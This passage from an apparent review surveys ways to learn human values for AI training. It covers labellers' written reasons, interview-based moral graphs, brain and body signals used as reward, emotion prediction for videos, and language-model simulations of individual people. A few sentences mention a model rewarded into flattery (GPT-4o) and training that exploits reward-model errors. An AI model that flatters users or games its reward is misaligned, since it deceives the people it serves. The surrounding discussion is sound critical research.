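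These experiments are compatible with the high correlations for homes. Morris and colleagues gave people a table of nearly all the features that could affect their choice, whereas people choosing stockings did not think of position as a consideration. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to notice when they aren't presented explicitly, as in most real choices. They also criticise much of the early research on this kind of choice for assuming that everybody adds up weighted scores, which would have made people look less self-aware than they were.

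### From a reason to a training signal

People's reasons for a choice can rule out explanations that the choice alone leaves open. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, which is longer, says which words it can't interpret and asks for context. A labeller preferred the longer response and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that reason, a system might infer that people like detail.

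Their method turns such reasons into a constitution, a list of written principles for training a language model. In one of their examples, a user wants an in-depth explanation but does not name a topic. Both responses ask for the topic, and one adds a plan to use simple language, give examples and finish with a summary. The labeller slightly prefers the response with the plan, and writes that it is more structured and less likely to confuse.

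A language model rewrites this reason as two general principles, one about giving a clear and detailed plan and another about using specific, structured information. Software then groups similar principles from all the labellers, and a language model summarises the five most central ones in each group. To choose among the summaries, Bell and colleagues test how well each predicts the labellers' choices. A language model picks the response that fits the principle better, or abstains if the principle is irrelevant, and the principle's score is

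correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

The 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that was right in 40 of 50 relevant comparisons would score 0.68, while one that was right in all four of its relevant comparisons would score 0.31.

This step partly protects against invented reasons. If a reason had nothing to do with people's choices, the principle made from it should predict those choices badly. But the step also removes any value that people sincerely hold and fail to act on. If the man had explained his choices by saying that he cares about sleep, the principle made from that reason would wrongly predict 80 of his 100 nights.

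The reasons labellers give for their comparisons also cover only the subjects that come up in those comparisons. Labellers rarely mention safety if the responses they see are already safe. The researchers therefore took half of the constitution from a survey called PRISM, in which people described how AI should behave before they talked to any models. People mentioned fairness in 11.5% of the survey answers but in only 0.7% of the reasons for comparisons.

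The finished constitution had ten principles. Bell and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. They had a model critique and revise responses according to the principles, then used AI-generated comparisons for direct preference optimization. The training signal was therefore preference data again, except that a model applying written principles made the comparisons.

The researchers also built a second constitution from the labellers' choices alone, without reasons or survey answers. Of 51 people who read both, 41 personally preferred the one built with reasons. In tests with 100 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, they judged that 11% of responses from the model trained on the constitution built with reasons contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the other model. The two models scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge and social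 bias.

These results do not show that the reasons helped, because only one constitution included the survey answers. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured that constitution, and these themes were much more common in the survey than in the labellers' reasons. When another 50 people judged the principles one at a time, the two sets did about equally well, with a slight edge for the principles inferred from choices alone. A fair test of reasons would add the same survey answers to both constitutions. Bell and colleagues accept that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, even when the data include reasons.

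### Interviews and moral graphs

A written reason is usually a sentence or two, and nobody asks a follow-up question. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use a chatbot to interview people instead. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, and count only those that matter to the person for their own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the wish for intimacy reflects what the person cherishes.

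In their interviews, a chatbot running a version of GPT-4 presented a difficult request to ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what the reply should consider. One participant answered that abortion was murder. The chatbot then asked about hard decisions in her own life. She said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and concerned mainly about herself. Now, she said, she would think about other people's feelings and the full outcome, and look to the Bible for guidance.

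GPT-4 summarised this in a "values card" titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that it should do so only for Christians, because encouraging other faiths would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card was only about how ChatGPT would treat her, and she accepted it with the same restriction. But the researchers were collecting values for a model that would serve everyone, and the card she had seen covered all religions. The interview drew out something more personal than a slogan, but it also recorded a value that she had repeatedly qualified.

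To combine the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants which values are wiser. For instance, a parent may want ChatGPT's help with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. One card recommends inspiring discipline, and another recommends igniting curiosity. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from discipline to curiosity because they come to see it as a better route to achievement. Participants read the story and say whether the person became wiser. If most agree, the researchers draw an arrow from discipline to curiosity for that context. The cards and arrows make up a moral graph.

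They then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, some of the credit that A earned from B passes on to D. In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of this ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers see this as evidence that the method can find expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are, though it is a single example.

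A representative sample of 500 Americans produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and half the participants finished within 15 minutes. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair position in the graph. These figures measure approval and don't show that a card predicts what its author would choose or still endorse a year later.

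Participants were about equally likely to judge a value wise for their chosen request whether it came from interviews about that request (38.2%) or about another one (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are general enough to sound wise in any situation, which would undermine the claim that they give a model precise guidance.

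The main weakness is that GPT-4 writes the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, but don't know by how much. Telling each story in both directions would help measure this. If people agreed that someone had become wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, and also by moving from curiosity to discipline, the arrows would reflect good storytelling.

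Klingefjord and colleagues describe how a developer could train a model on the graph, but they did not train one. The developer would identify the context of a conversation, look up the highest-ranked value for that context, and have people or a language model rate how well each response follows that value's card. The developer could then train a reward model on these ratings.

### Thick models of value

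In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include all three designers of the moral graph, present values cards as one example of a broader approach, the "thick model of value." Such a model limits what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without settling which values anyone should hold. They want it to separate values from passing tastes and addictions, represent norms that people share, and carry over to new situations. Rankings leave out reasons, so they can't show whether someone who puts work before family does so out of ambition or social pressure. Ordinary text can contain reasons, but a written list of principles does not distinguish a value from a slogan.

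Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, and it is not clear that the structure can do what they want. An interviewer could ask the man what he pays attention to when he starts another episode. If he mentioned suspense and the pleasure of good acting, and said he cherished them for their own sake, his answer would qualify as a value whether he was describing a love of drama or justifying a habit. The distinction between a value and an addiction would then depend on his own account of himself, or on other people's view of which is wiser.

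Requiring people to spell out their values may also exclude some of them. Cash and Oppenheimer suggest that parents may have a strong sense of when a school feels right but be unable to justify it by the school's features. An interviewer who kept asking such a parent for reasons would probably get some, but research on choice blindness suggests that those reasons might have little to do with the feeling.

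## Measuring evaluation in the brain and body

Instruments that record the brain or the pulse might capture evaluations that people can't put into words, such as a parent's sense that a school feels right. They can also take readings without interrupting the person. To use those readings, researchers need a reason to think the brain produces a signal of value, and a way to distinguish that signal from other brain activity.

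### Affect as a value signal

Sotala (2016) gives a reason in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starting from the difference between reward and value in reinforcement learning. Reward is what an agent receives now, and the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. A hungry person gets no reward from standing in a kitchen, but values being there because kitchens have led to food before. On Sotala's account, evolution made people find certain things rewarding, and the brain learns from experience which situations lead to them. It groups those situations under concepts and marks each concept with affect, a positive or negative feeling. He defines human values as the concepts marked in this way.

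If affect encodes value, it should change with a person's needs and spread from an outcome to whatever leads to it. Sotala gives examples of both. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes, but they seek and enjoy salt when their bodies are short of it. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later avoid any situation in which a friend might suggest one. A reinforcement learning program passes value back from a state to earlier states in much the same way.

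Sotala suggests that a system could map a person's concepts, record the affect attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. He calls his definition of values preliminary. It doesn't yet make new predictions or fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. The second gap matters for the man with the television series, who wants to watch the episode at bedtime but wishes the next morning that he had slept.

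Some researchers go further and treat valence itself as what people value. One objection is that values belong to a higher level of description. Even if a chess program were trying to control the centre, this would not be apparent from a complete record of its memory until someone translated the record into chess terms. Similarly, affect might show how strongly someone evaluates something without showing what they are evaluating. A strong positive signal while someone thinks about honesty doesn't show whether they value telling the truth or having a reputation for it. Sotala's version partly avoids this problem by attaching affect to concepts, but a system would then have to identify the concepts as well as the feelings.

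### How to build a decoder

A value decoder is a program that estimates someone's evaluation from a recording of their brain or body. To build one, researchers show a person something, such as a photograph of a snack, and record the response. They then reduce the recording to a list of numbers, called features. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) cut their recordings into windows of about five to seven seconds and calculated six statistics, such as the average and the slope, for each of eight measurements, which gave 48 features per window.

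Every recording also needs a label, the answer that the decoder should learn to give. If the label is a choice between two items, a simple decoder is

P(A over B) = σ(w · (x_A − x_B))

where x_A and x_B are the features recorded while the person looked at each item, and w is a list of weights that training adjusts until the predictions fit the labels. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with w·x in place of the reward. In effect, the decoder is a reward model whose input is brain activity instead of text. Researchers test it on items that they left out of training and, in a harder test, on people they left out.

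Each recording method has its own limits, some of which Donoso (2026) compares in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Method | What it records | Advantages | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Blood flow and oxygen across the whole brain | Locates activity well, even deep in the brain | Slow and expensive, and the person must lie still |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Fast, cheap and portable | Locates activity poorly, and mainly covers the brain's outer layer |
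| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood flow near the brain's surface, using infrared light | Portable, and tolerates some movement | Lags by several seconds and misses deep regions |
| Pulse, skin conductance and pupil size | Bodily arousal | Easiest to record | Cannot easily separate delight from fear |

### Predicting choices that nobody has made yet

When economists ask what people would pay for something hypothetical, the answers tend to be too high and to favour options that look virtuous. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, therefore tested whether brain activity could predict choices without asking people any questions. People lay in an fMRI scanner and looked at pictures of 100 snacks, with no decision to make. Afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to choose between the snacks in 50 pairs,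 with each snack in only one pair, and carried out one of the choices. For each person, the researchers fitted a model to 48 pairs, predicted the choices in the other two, and repeated this with different pairs left out.

The models did significantly better than guessing for just over half of the people, and predicted 68.2% of those people's choices correctly. If the models had done no better than guessing for everyone else, the average over the whole group would have been about 60%.

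Smith and colleagues cared more about whether the models' probabilities were accurate. A model is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. But a model that always predicted 50% could be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely choices from unlikely ones. The successful models' probabilities implied they would be right 72.9% of the time, which was slightly overconfident. When their predicted probability of a choice rose by 10 percentage points, the actual frequency rose by about 8 points.

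The researchers also predicted choices for new groups of people, and they consider the results good enough to show that the approach is feasible. The achievement is modest, since asking people which snack they want would be cheaper than measuring their brain activity and might well be more accurate. The researchers didn't test whether brain activity adds anything to what people can report. The method would be most useful where reports are biased or people can't explain their choices, and snacks are a poor test of that.

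### Training a robot on error signals

When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response within a fraction of a second. EEG can detect this response without the viewer pressing a button. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used it to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting nearby objects.

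They trained a decoder on an existing set of recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot. For each two-second stretch, the decoder estimated the probability p that the viewer had seen an error, and the arm received the reward

r = 1 − p

along with signals from the task itself, such as finishing it or hitting an obstacle. The researchers compared this with a "sparse" reward, which covered only success and collisions, and a "dense" reward, which also told the arm how closely it was following an ideal path.

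| Reward | Success rate in the last third of training |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 |
| Sparse plus brain signals | 0.39 |
| Dense | 0.54 |

Kim and colleagues describe the brain signals as performing comparably to the dense reward. Success rates varied so widely between runs that it is hard to say how much the two differ, but the brain signals clearly did better than the sparse reward.

The arm could learn from decoders that were mostly only 70 to 90% accurate. Learning at that accuracy is possible if the decoder's mistakes are random, because they average out over many attempts. Suppose a decoder scores each movement 1 for good or 0 for bad, and is right 80% of the time whatever the arm has done. Good movements then score 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2. At 60% accuracy the gap shrinks to 0.2, but good movements still get more reward on average. At 50% the gap disappears. If the decoder consistently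 judged one kind of bad movement to be good, more training would teach the arm to make that movement.

The experiment shows that noisy signals can help train a robot, but it doesn't show that the robot learned anyone's preferences. The 12 people never saw the simulated arm. The researchers replayed signals recorded from them earlier, so they had to use something other than a viewer's opinion to match each recording to what the arm was doing. Kim and colleagues hope that these signals will convey unstated preferences, such as how much space people like a robot to leave around objects. Testing that would require people to watch the arm as it learned.

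Even a perfect error detector would measure something narrower than value. With r = 1 − p, an adequate dinner and a superb one both receive nearly the maximum reward, because neither is a mistake. An arm that never moved might also score well, which is why the goal had to come from the task signals. Errors also depend on what people expect. If the man's television switched itself off at bedtime without warning, his brain might register an error on a night when he would be glad to have slept. A system can use an error signal to learn that someone thinks an action went wrong, but it needs other evidence to learn which outcomes are good.

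### Recordings from 25 people

Santaniello and colleagues wanted a signal with more levels than "error" and "no error". They used fNIRS to record 25 people during three tasks: a robot arm moving a block, a spacecraft landing between flags, and the game Flappy Bird. In some sessions people watched a program perform the task, and in others they performed it themselves. The programs performed well until the researchers made them fail, for example by shifting the probability of the best action onto the worst one. The researchers then used decoders to classify each window of brain activity by how well the task was going.

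The researchers scored the decoders with F1, a measure that falls when a decoder misses cases or raises false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scored 0.50 with two levels of performance and 0.33 with three. Decoders trained and tested on the same person averaged 0.79 for two levels and 0.75 for three. The windows overlapped, so these scores would be too high if neighbouring windows were split between the training and test data.

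Results for new people were much worse, but improved after the researchers adapted the decoder with 20% of the new person's data.

| | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| New person, no adaptation | 0.44 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| After adaptation | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Santaniello and colleagues report gains of 17% and 41%, but the scores they list for the six conditions imply a gain of only about 13% for two levels, from an average of 0.49 to 0.55. Both reported gains sound better than they are because the decoders started at or below chance. A useful product would probably need a calibration session for each user and more data than the researchers used.

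The labels came from the program's performance, and nobody asked the viewers what they thought of it. A failing robot arm jerked about or threw the block, so the decoder may have detected surprise or attention instead of disapproval. Participants also said two of the games were boring to watch, which may have weakened any evaluation there was to detect. The researchers have released the data as a first step and haven't yet trained an agent on these signals.

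### A proposal for language models

Donoso proposes extending this approach to the large models behind chatbots. The people who rate responses for reinforcement learning from human feedback would wear EEG headsets or lie in scanners while they read. A decoder would turn activity in regions associated with valuation into a number, B, and developers would add it to the ordinary reward. In the notation used earlier for a single prompt, the objective becomes

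maximise E[r(y) + αB(y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where α sets how much the brain signal counts. If the reward model rates two responses equally, the starting model is equally likely to produce either, and B is 1 higher for one of them, then with α equal to λ the trained model will favour that response by about 2.7 to 1.

Nobody can scan a person reading every response a model produces in training, so Donoso expects that another network would have to predict B for most responses. That network would be a second reward model, and training could exploit its errors as it exploits those of the first. If B measures pleasure, even an accurate B might reward flattery, because flattery feels good. Users' thumbs-up ratings seem to have rewarded flattery in GPT-4o. Donoso also suggests a more cautious use, weighting each person's rating by signs of their confidence in it.

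The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments of its own, but it cites one 2026 study in which EEG signals helped align a language model's output with people's preferences in image generation. Donoso is affiliated with Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. He acknowledges that brain data would need stronger privacy protections than ratings, because people can't choose what a scanner records the way they choose what to write on a form.

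### Decoders inherit the faults of their labels

Bernheim (2008) writes in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* that brain regions "are not etched with functional labels". Researchers call a pattern of brain activity pleasurable because people choose things that produce it or report pleasure while it occurs. Bernheim concludes that brain data cannot measure welfare independently of choices and reports.

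The man's case shows why. Suppose researchers trained a decoder on his 100 nights, with his choices as labels. It would learn weights that reproduced his behaviour, so that

w · (x_episode − x_sleep) = ln 4, or about 1.39

His choices already showed this gap without a scanner, and both explanations of those choices still fit it. A decoder trained on his morning remarks would favour sleep instead. Someone would still have to decide which labels to trust, because the recordings alone don't determine that.

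Supporters of neural measures point out that brain signals, bodily signals and reported feelings tend to agree. Bernheim replies that this agreement shows only that the measures have something in common, which may not be well-being. He also doubts that brain data can correct people's reports. If researchers correct reports using brain activity that predicts choices, they are treating choices as the better evidence. If they use activity that predicts reports, it is hard to see how they could discover that the reports were wrong.

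His argument is strong when people's errors are systematic but weaker when they are random. A decoder trained on thousands of answers will average out occasional wrong button presses, and could then be more accurate than a single answer. Researchers might also train a decoder only on occasions when the man's choice, his enjoyment and his morning verdict all agreed, and then apply it to the nights when they conflicted. This assumes that agreement is a sign of real value, and that the brain signal means the same thing on both kinds of night.

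### From a brain region to a state of mind

A signal can also mislead because most brain regions do more than one job. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack warned against inferring a mental process from activity in a region that often accompanies it. Suppose a region is active in 80% of pleasant moments and 40% of other moments. If half of all moments are pleasant, the chance that an active region indicates pleasure is

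(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 67%

If a brain region were active in 80% of all moments, pleasant or not, its activity would not help us identify the pleasant ones. Donoso cites Poldrack's warning about this problem, and his own survey provides an example. Studies have linked the ventral striatum, one of the regions he proposes to record, to expected reward, physical and mental effort, the search for novelty, and the discovery that a new rule works. If it responds while someone reads a chatbot's answer, that person may have enjoyed the answer or found it surprising.

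Knowing which brain regions are involved in a decision doesn't tell us whether it is biased either. In a 2004 experiment, choices that involved an immediate reward activated different regions from choices between delayed ones. Some people took this as evidence that the brain gives immediate rewards an inconsistent extra weight, like the pull in the second explanation of the man's behaviour. Bernheim points out that a computer program could evaluate immediate and delayed rewards in separate subroutines and still choose consistently, or use a single subroutine and choose inconsistently. A scan showing that one part of the man's brain dealt with tonight and another with tomorrow would therefore not show that he was making a mistake.

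Measurement error adds to these problems. Suppose that real differences in value and random noise contribute equally to a signal, and both are normally distributed. A response that scores 2 points above average will then be, on average, only 1 point better. A system that searches for the highest scores will find many responses that scored well because of noise. Repeated measurements can reduce this kind of noise, but Bernheim warns that some of the noise may depend on things like complexity. If complicated answers add 1 to the signal because they take effort to read, a system will choose them even when they are slightly worse, no matter how many measurements it averages.

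### Wanting and liking

A signal that predicts what people choose may measure how much they want something rather than how much they like it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguished the two in the 1990s. Wanting resembles appetite or craving, while liking is the pleasure of having the thing. As Sotala notes, the two rely on distinct neural processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. In some of the best-known experiments, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of their brains stopped eating, but still made their usual facial expressions of pleasure when researchers put something sweet in their mouths.

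This distinction could help explain the man's behaviour. In the second explanation of his choices, the pull toward the episode could be wanting and the value he places on sleep liking. A decoder trained on his choices would detect only the combined effect. A decoder that measured only liking would rank sleep above the episode, and so would distinguish two explanations that no number of his choices could distinguish. This is probably the best argument for looking inside the brain. But researchers would need to label the recordings with something that tracks liking, such as his ratings during the episode and through the following day, and the usual doubts about self-report would apply to those labels.

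Even with a clean signal for wanting and another for liking, someone would have to decide which one counts. Sotala chooses liking because things that people want without liking seem closer to compulsions than to values, though he calls this a conjecture that needs further investigation. But people also want to finish a difficult degree or care for a sick parent, and may get little pleasure from either. They would hardly call these aims compulsions, and a system that counted only liking would ignore them. A system that counted only wanting would treat compulsions as values. For example, Donoso describes the ventral striatum as driving motivation and effort, so a language model trained to excite it might become hard to stop using without being enjoyable or helpful.

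### What brain data can add

Bernheim takes a middle position between economists who regard neuroscience as essential and those who consider it irrelevant. He is most sceptical about using it to measure welfare. Besides the problem of labels, researchers may overlook relevant brain regions and give too much weight to physical sensations because they are easy to detect. They would also need a rule for combining signals from different regions. Bernheim further doubts that welfare consists of brain activity, as do philosophers who reject a life of brain stimulation.

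Adding up signals over time is also difficult, because even with perfect readings, someone would have to decide how much each moment should count. If the man already enjoys the night less because he dreads being tired, subtracting the next day's tiredness would count part of that tiredness twice.

Bernheim is more hopeful about prediction. If we know how a computer behaves only in some situations, its code would show us what it will do in others, and understanding the brain might help in the same way. But neuroscientists have only parts of the code. A person facing an unfamiliar decision may use brain systems that were inactive in every earlier experiment, so a model built from those experiments could predict worse than one based on behaviour alone. Bernheim leaves the question to experiment, and five years later he and other researchers scanned people as they looked at snacks. The researchers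 avoided some of his objections because they claimed only to predict choices, which they could check.

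## Predicting human reactions with learned models

A brain scanner can only record how someone responds to things they have already seen. A system choosing what to do needs predictions of how people would respond to outcomes that don't exist yet, and it may have thousands of outcomes to compare. Researchers therefore train models on people's recorded reactions and use the models' predictions in place of new reactions. Some of these models predict how a typical viewer would feel about a video. Others imitate a particular person or predict how raters would judge a chatbot's answers.

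### Predicting how videos make people feel

Video recommendation systems often rely on how long people watch, which can favour clips that make viewers envious or angry. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) tried to predict viewers' feelings instead. They collected short clips from Reddit and Instagram, removed the sound, and paid 400 online workers, mostly Americans, to label the clips.

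Their first dataset contains 61,046 clips and covers 27 emotions. About 13 people watched each clip, selected the emotions it made them feel and rated the strength of each from 1 to 10. Models trained on 50,000 of the clips then predicted the main emotion for the rest. A prediction counted as correct if it was among the three strongest emotions in the viewers' labels. The best model was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing and 35.7% for always answering "amusement".

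The second dataset ranks 26,670 of these clips by pleasantness. Workers compared clips in pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to train a program to score each clip's pleasantness. The program is therefore a reward model for video, trained on preference data. The best version picked the more pleasant clip in 86.7% of pairs, but it put whole lists of three or four clips in the right order only 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It had first been trained on another dataset to recognise human actions, such as sports. Without that training, the same model was right in only 63.4% of pairs, so much of its accuracy came from recognising what was happening in the clip.

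Pleasantness also depended on more than joy. A simple statistical model using only how much joy each clip evoked picked the more pleasant of two clips 51% of the time, which is about chance. With all 27 emotions, it was right 89.6% of the time.

### The question behind the labels

The workers who compared clips for pleasantness mostly predicted other people's reactions rather than reporting their own. The instructions asked which video they thought other workers would find more pleasant, and told them to use their own view if uncertain. Nine workers judged each pair, and Mazeika and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least eight agreed.

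Asking workers to answer for other people makes the data consistent, but it can hide differences in taste. Suppose 60% of workers prefer clips of dogs to clips of gardens, the other 40% prefer gardens, and everyone knows that dogs are more popular. If workers answered for themselves, at least eight out of nine would agree on only about 7% of such pairs, and the researchers would discard the rest. If they answer for other people, all nine choose the dogs, and the pair enters the dataset as unanimous. A model trained on such data would learn what people believe to be popular.

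Discarding disputed pairs also makes the test easier. On the remaining pairs, each worker agreed with the majority at least 89% of the time on average, so the model's 86.7% is close to what one more worker might have achieved. But that figure does not measure how well the model predicts reactions to pairs that divide people, where a personal assistant most needs information about its particular user. Mazeika and colleagues warn that their labels do not represent individuals or different cultures, and discourage using them in a product.

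The emotion labels come closer to what people felt, because the instructions asked how each clip "makes you feel". They are still self-reports, limited by the form's rules. Workers had to select at least one emotion, and a second if they selected amusement, so a viewer who felt nothing, or only amusement, could not record that.

### Newer models and felt emotion

General-purpose models can now make such predictions without special training on the task. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) tests them on the emotions a video evokes in viewers and the emotions people in the video express. On single videos, GPT-5.4 scored 66.95% for evoked emotion and 70.44% for expressed emotion. Questions about pairs of videos were much harder, and the best models scored 54.38% and 54.93%. These tasks differ from those of 2022, so the scores can't be used to measure progress since then. They suggest that predicting what a viewer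 feels is slightly harder than recognising what someone on screen is feeling.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares people's ratings of short videos with ratings from models given a profile of each person. The study had a sample of 673, and its 17 questions covered emotional arousal, dramatic impact and novelty. The models' ratings were too low on average and bunched towards the middle of the scale. A system that relied on them would underestimate strong reactions, which usually matter most.

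*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) reports that the judgements of videos by a model of this kind matched the way viewers' brains organise emotion more closely than people's own ratings did. But those ratings were averages over only 9 to 17 online workers, and the brain recordings came from a separate study. The model's match may have been closer because its judgements were less noisy than such a small average. The result doesn't show that the model can judge a viewer's feelings better than the viewer can.

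### Simulating a particular person

Other researchers give a language model information about one person and instruct it to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test based on interviews. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and their views on social issues. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes), a personality questionnaire and several economic games played for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

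The current version of the study runs its simulations on Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers put a person's interview transcript, survey answers or both into the prompt, leave out the answer to the question they are testing, and compare the model's answer with the person's. They also remove questions that overlap closely with the interview.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
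|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing a person's age, sex, race and politics barely improved accuracy over knowing nothing about them. The two-hour interview added nine points. Most of that gain didn't require the full two hours, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

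The last row matters because nobody should expect a simulation to predict people better than they repeat themselves. Researchers often divide by it. An earlier version of the study reported 85% for simulations based on interviews, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this meant 85% of people's own consistency, and not 85% agreement. By the same calculation, the best prompted simulation now scores 72.8/79.5, or 92%. But always giving the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or 75%, without any information about the person. A fairer measure is how much of the distance between those two benchmarks the simulation covers:

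(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%

The simulations also predicted personality scores well. The correlation with people's real scores was 0.86, compared with 0.73 from demographics alone and 0.95 when people retook the test themselves.

They did not help predict choices in the economic games, in which people decided how much money to share or whether to trust someone with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the simulation with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and the values they express, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

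This failure is not necessarily a bad sign for value learning. A simulation built from an interview with the man who watches his series every night would probably say that he wants to sleep, and so would mispredict 80 nights in 100. Whether that makes it a poor model of his values depends on whether his choices or his words are better evidence of them, which a test of predictive accuracy can't determine.

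### Models trained on choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, instead trained a model on what people did. They converted 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, and fine-tuned the open language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice. For people who were not in its training data, Centaur typically gave their actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for the original Llama. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well in new versions of familiar tasks, such as a game from its training data in which the spaceships were replaced with magic carpets.

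Predicting someone's next choice is easier when the model can see all their earlier ones. A model that stands in for a person has to continue from its own choices, so small errors can accumulate. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way in three tasks and found patterns of behaviour similar to people's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) ran the same kind of test and was more sceptical. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) still found Centaur useful for developing theories of decision-making. Its AI agents developed them by running fifty experiments on Centaur, and it reports, based on ten experiments with people, that such theories can also explain human behaviour.

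Centaur models the policy, π, and has no separate reward function, so even if its predictions were perfect, researchers could not tell from them which of a person's choices were mistakes. To use Centaur for value learning, they would have to either find values inside the model or infer them from its simulated choices, which would require the same normative assumptions as inferring them from real choices.

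### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A value learner has to predict reactions to situations that its data do not cover. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each "digital twin" was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and the twins answered the questions from those studies too. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1.

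Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the scale. The table converts this into points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the model knew about the person | Average error, in points | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 1.51 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 2.23 | 0.00 |

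The extra information about a person reduced the error by less than a tenth of a point. It improved the correlation more, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Their twins would each be one point off whether they answered 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, but only the second pair of answers correctly shows who feels less in control.

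Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is weak. People's own inconsistency could explain some of the shortfall, but probably not much. If their answers correlated only 0.5 with their answers two weeks later, correcting for this would raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.20/√0.5, or 0.28. No setup did better than 0.23, even with other models such as the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Using Centaur as the base made the predictions worse, possibly because it builds on an older language model.

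Park and colleagues got better results partly because their prediction task was easier. Their simulations predicted answers about politics, religion and family from interviews and surveys that covered similar ground. By their own estimate, the interviews contained the answers to about 10% of the questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%. Peng and colleagues used new studies and new materials, which is closer to what a value learner faces. They found that twins did worse than usual on questions that asked for a positive or negative evaluation, and on questions where one answer looked more respectable than another.

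### Averages and the people they leave out

Some errors about individuals cancel out when answers are averaged across a group, but the twins' average answers still differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying ten real people would give an average about as accurate. For the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues found a difference of 0.31 when the simulations used only demographics and 0.16 when they used interviews and surveys. By the same rough calculation, the simulations using interviews and surveys estimate average answers about as accurately as a survey of 40 people would.

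Predictions of a whole population's answers can be close without being much better than simple alternatives. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the share of answers that would have to change to match a real survey. On questions outside its model's training data, the share was 4.5%, against 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for assuming that every group matched the national figures. But those questions came from families of surveys in the training data. In another test on new questions, the model was less accurate than its benchmarks.

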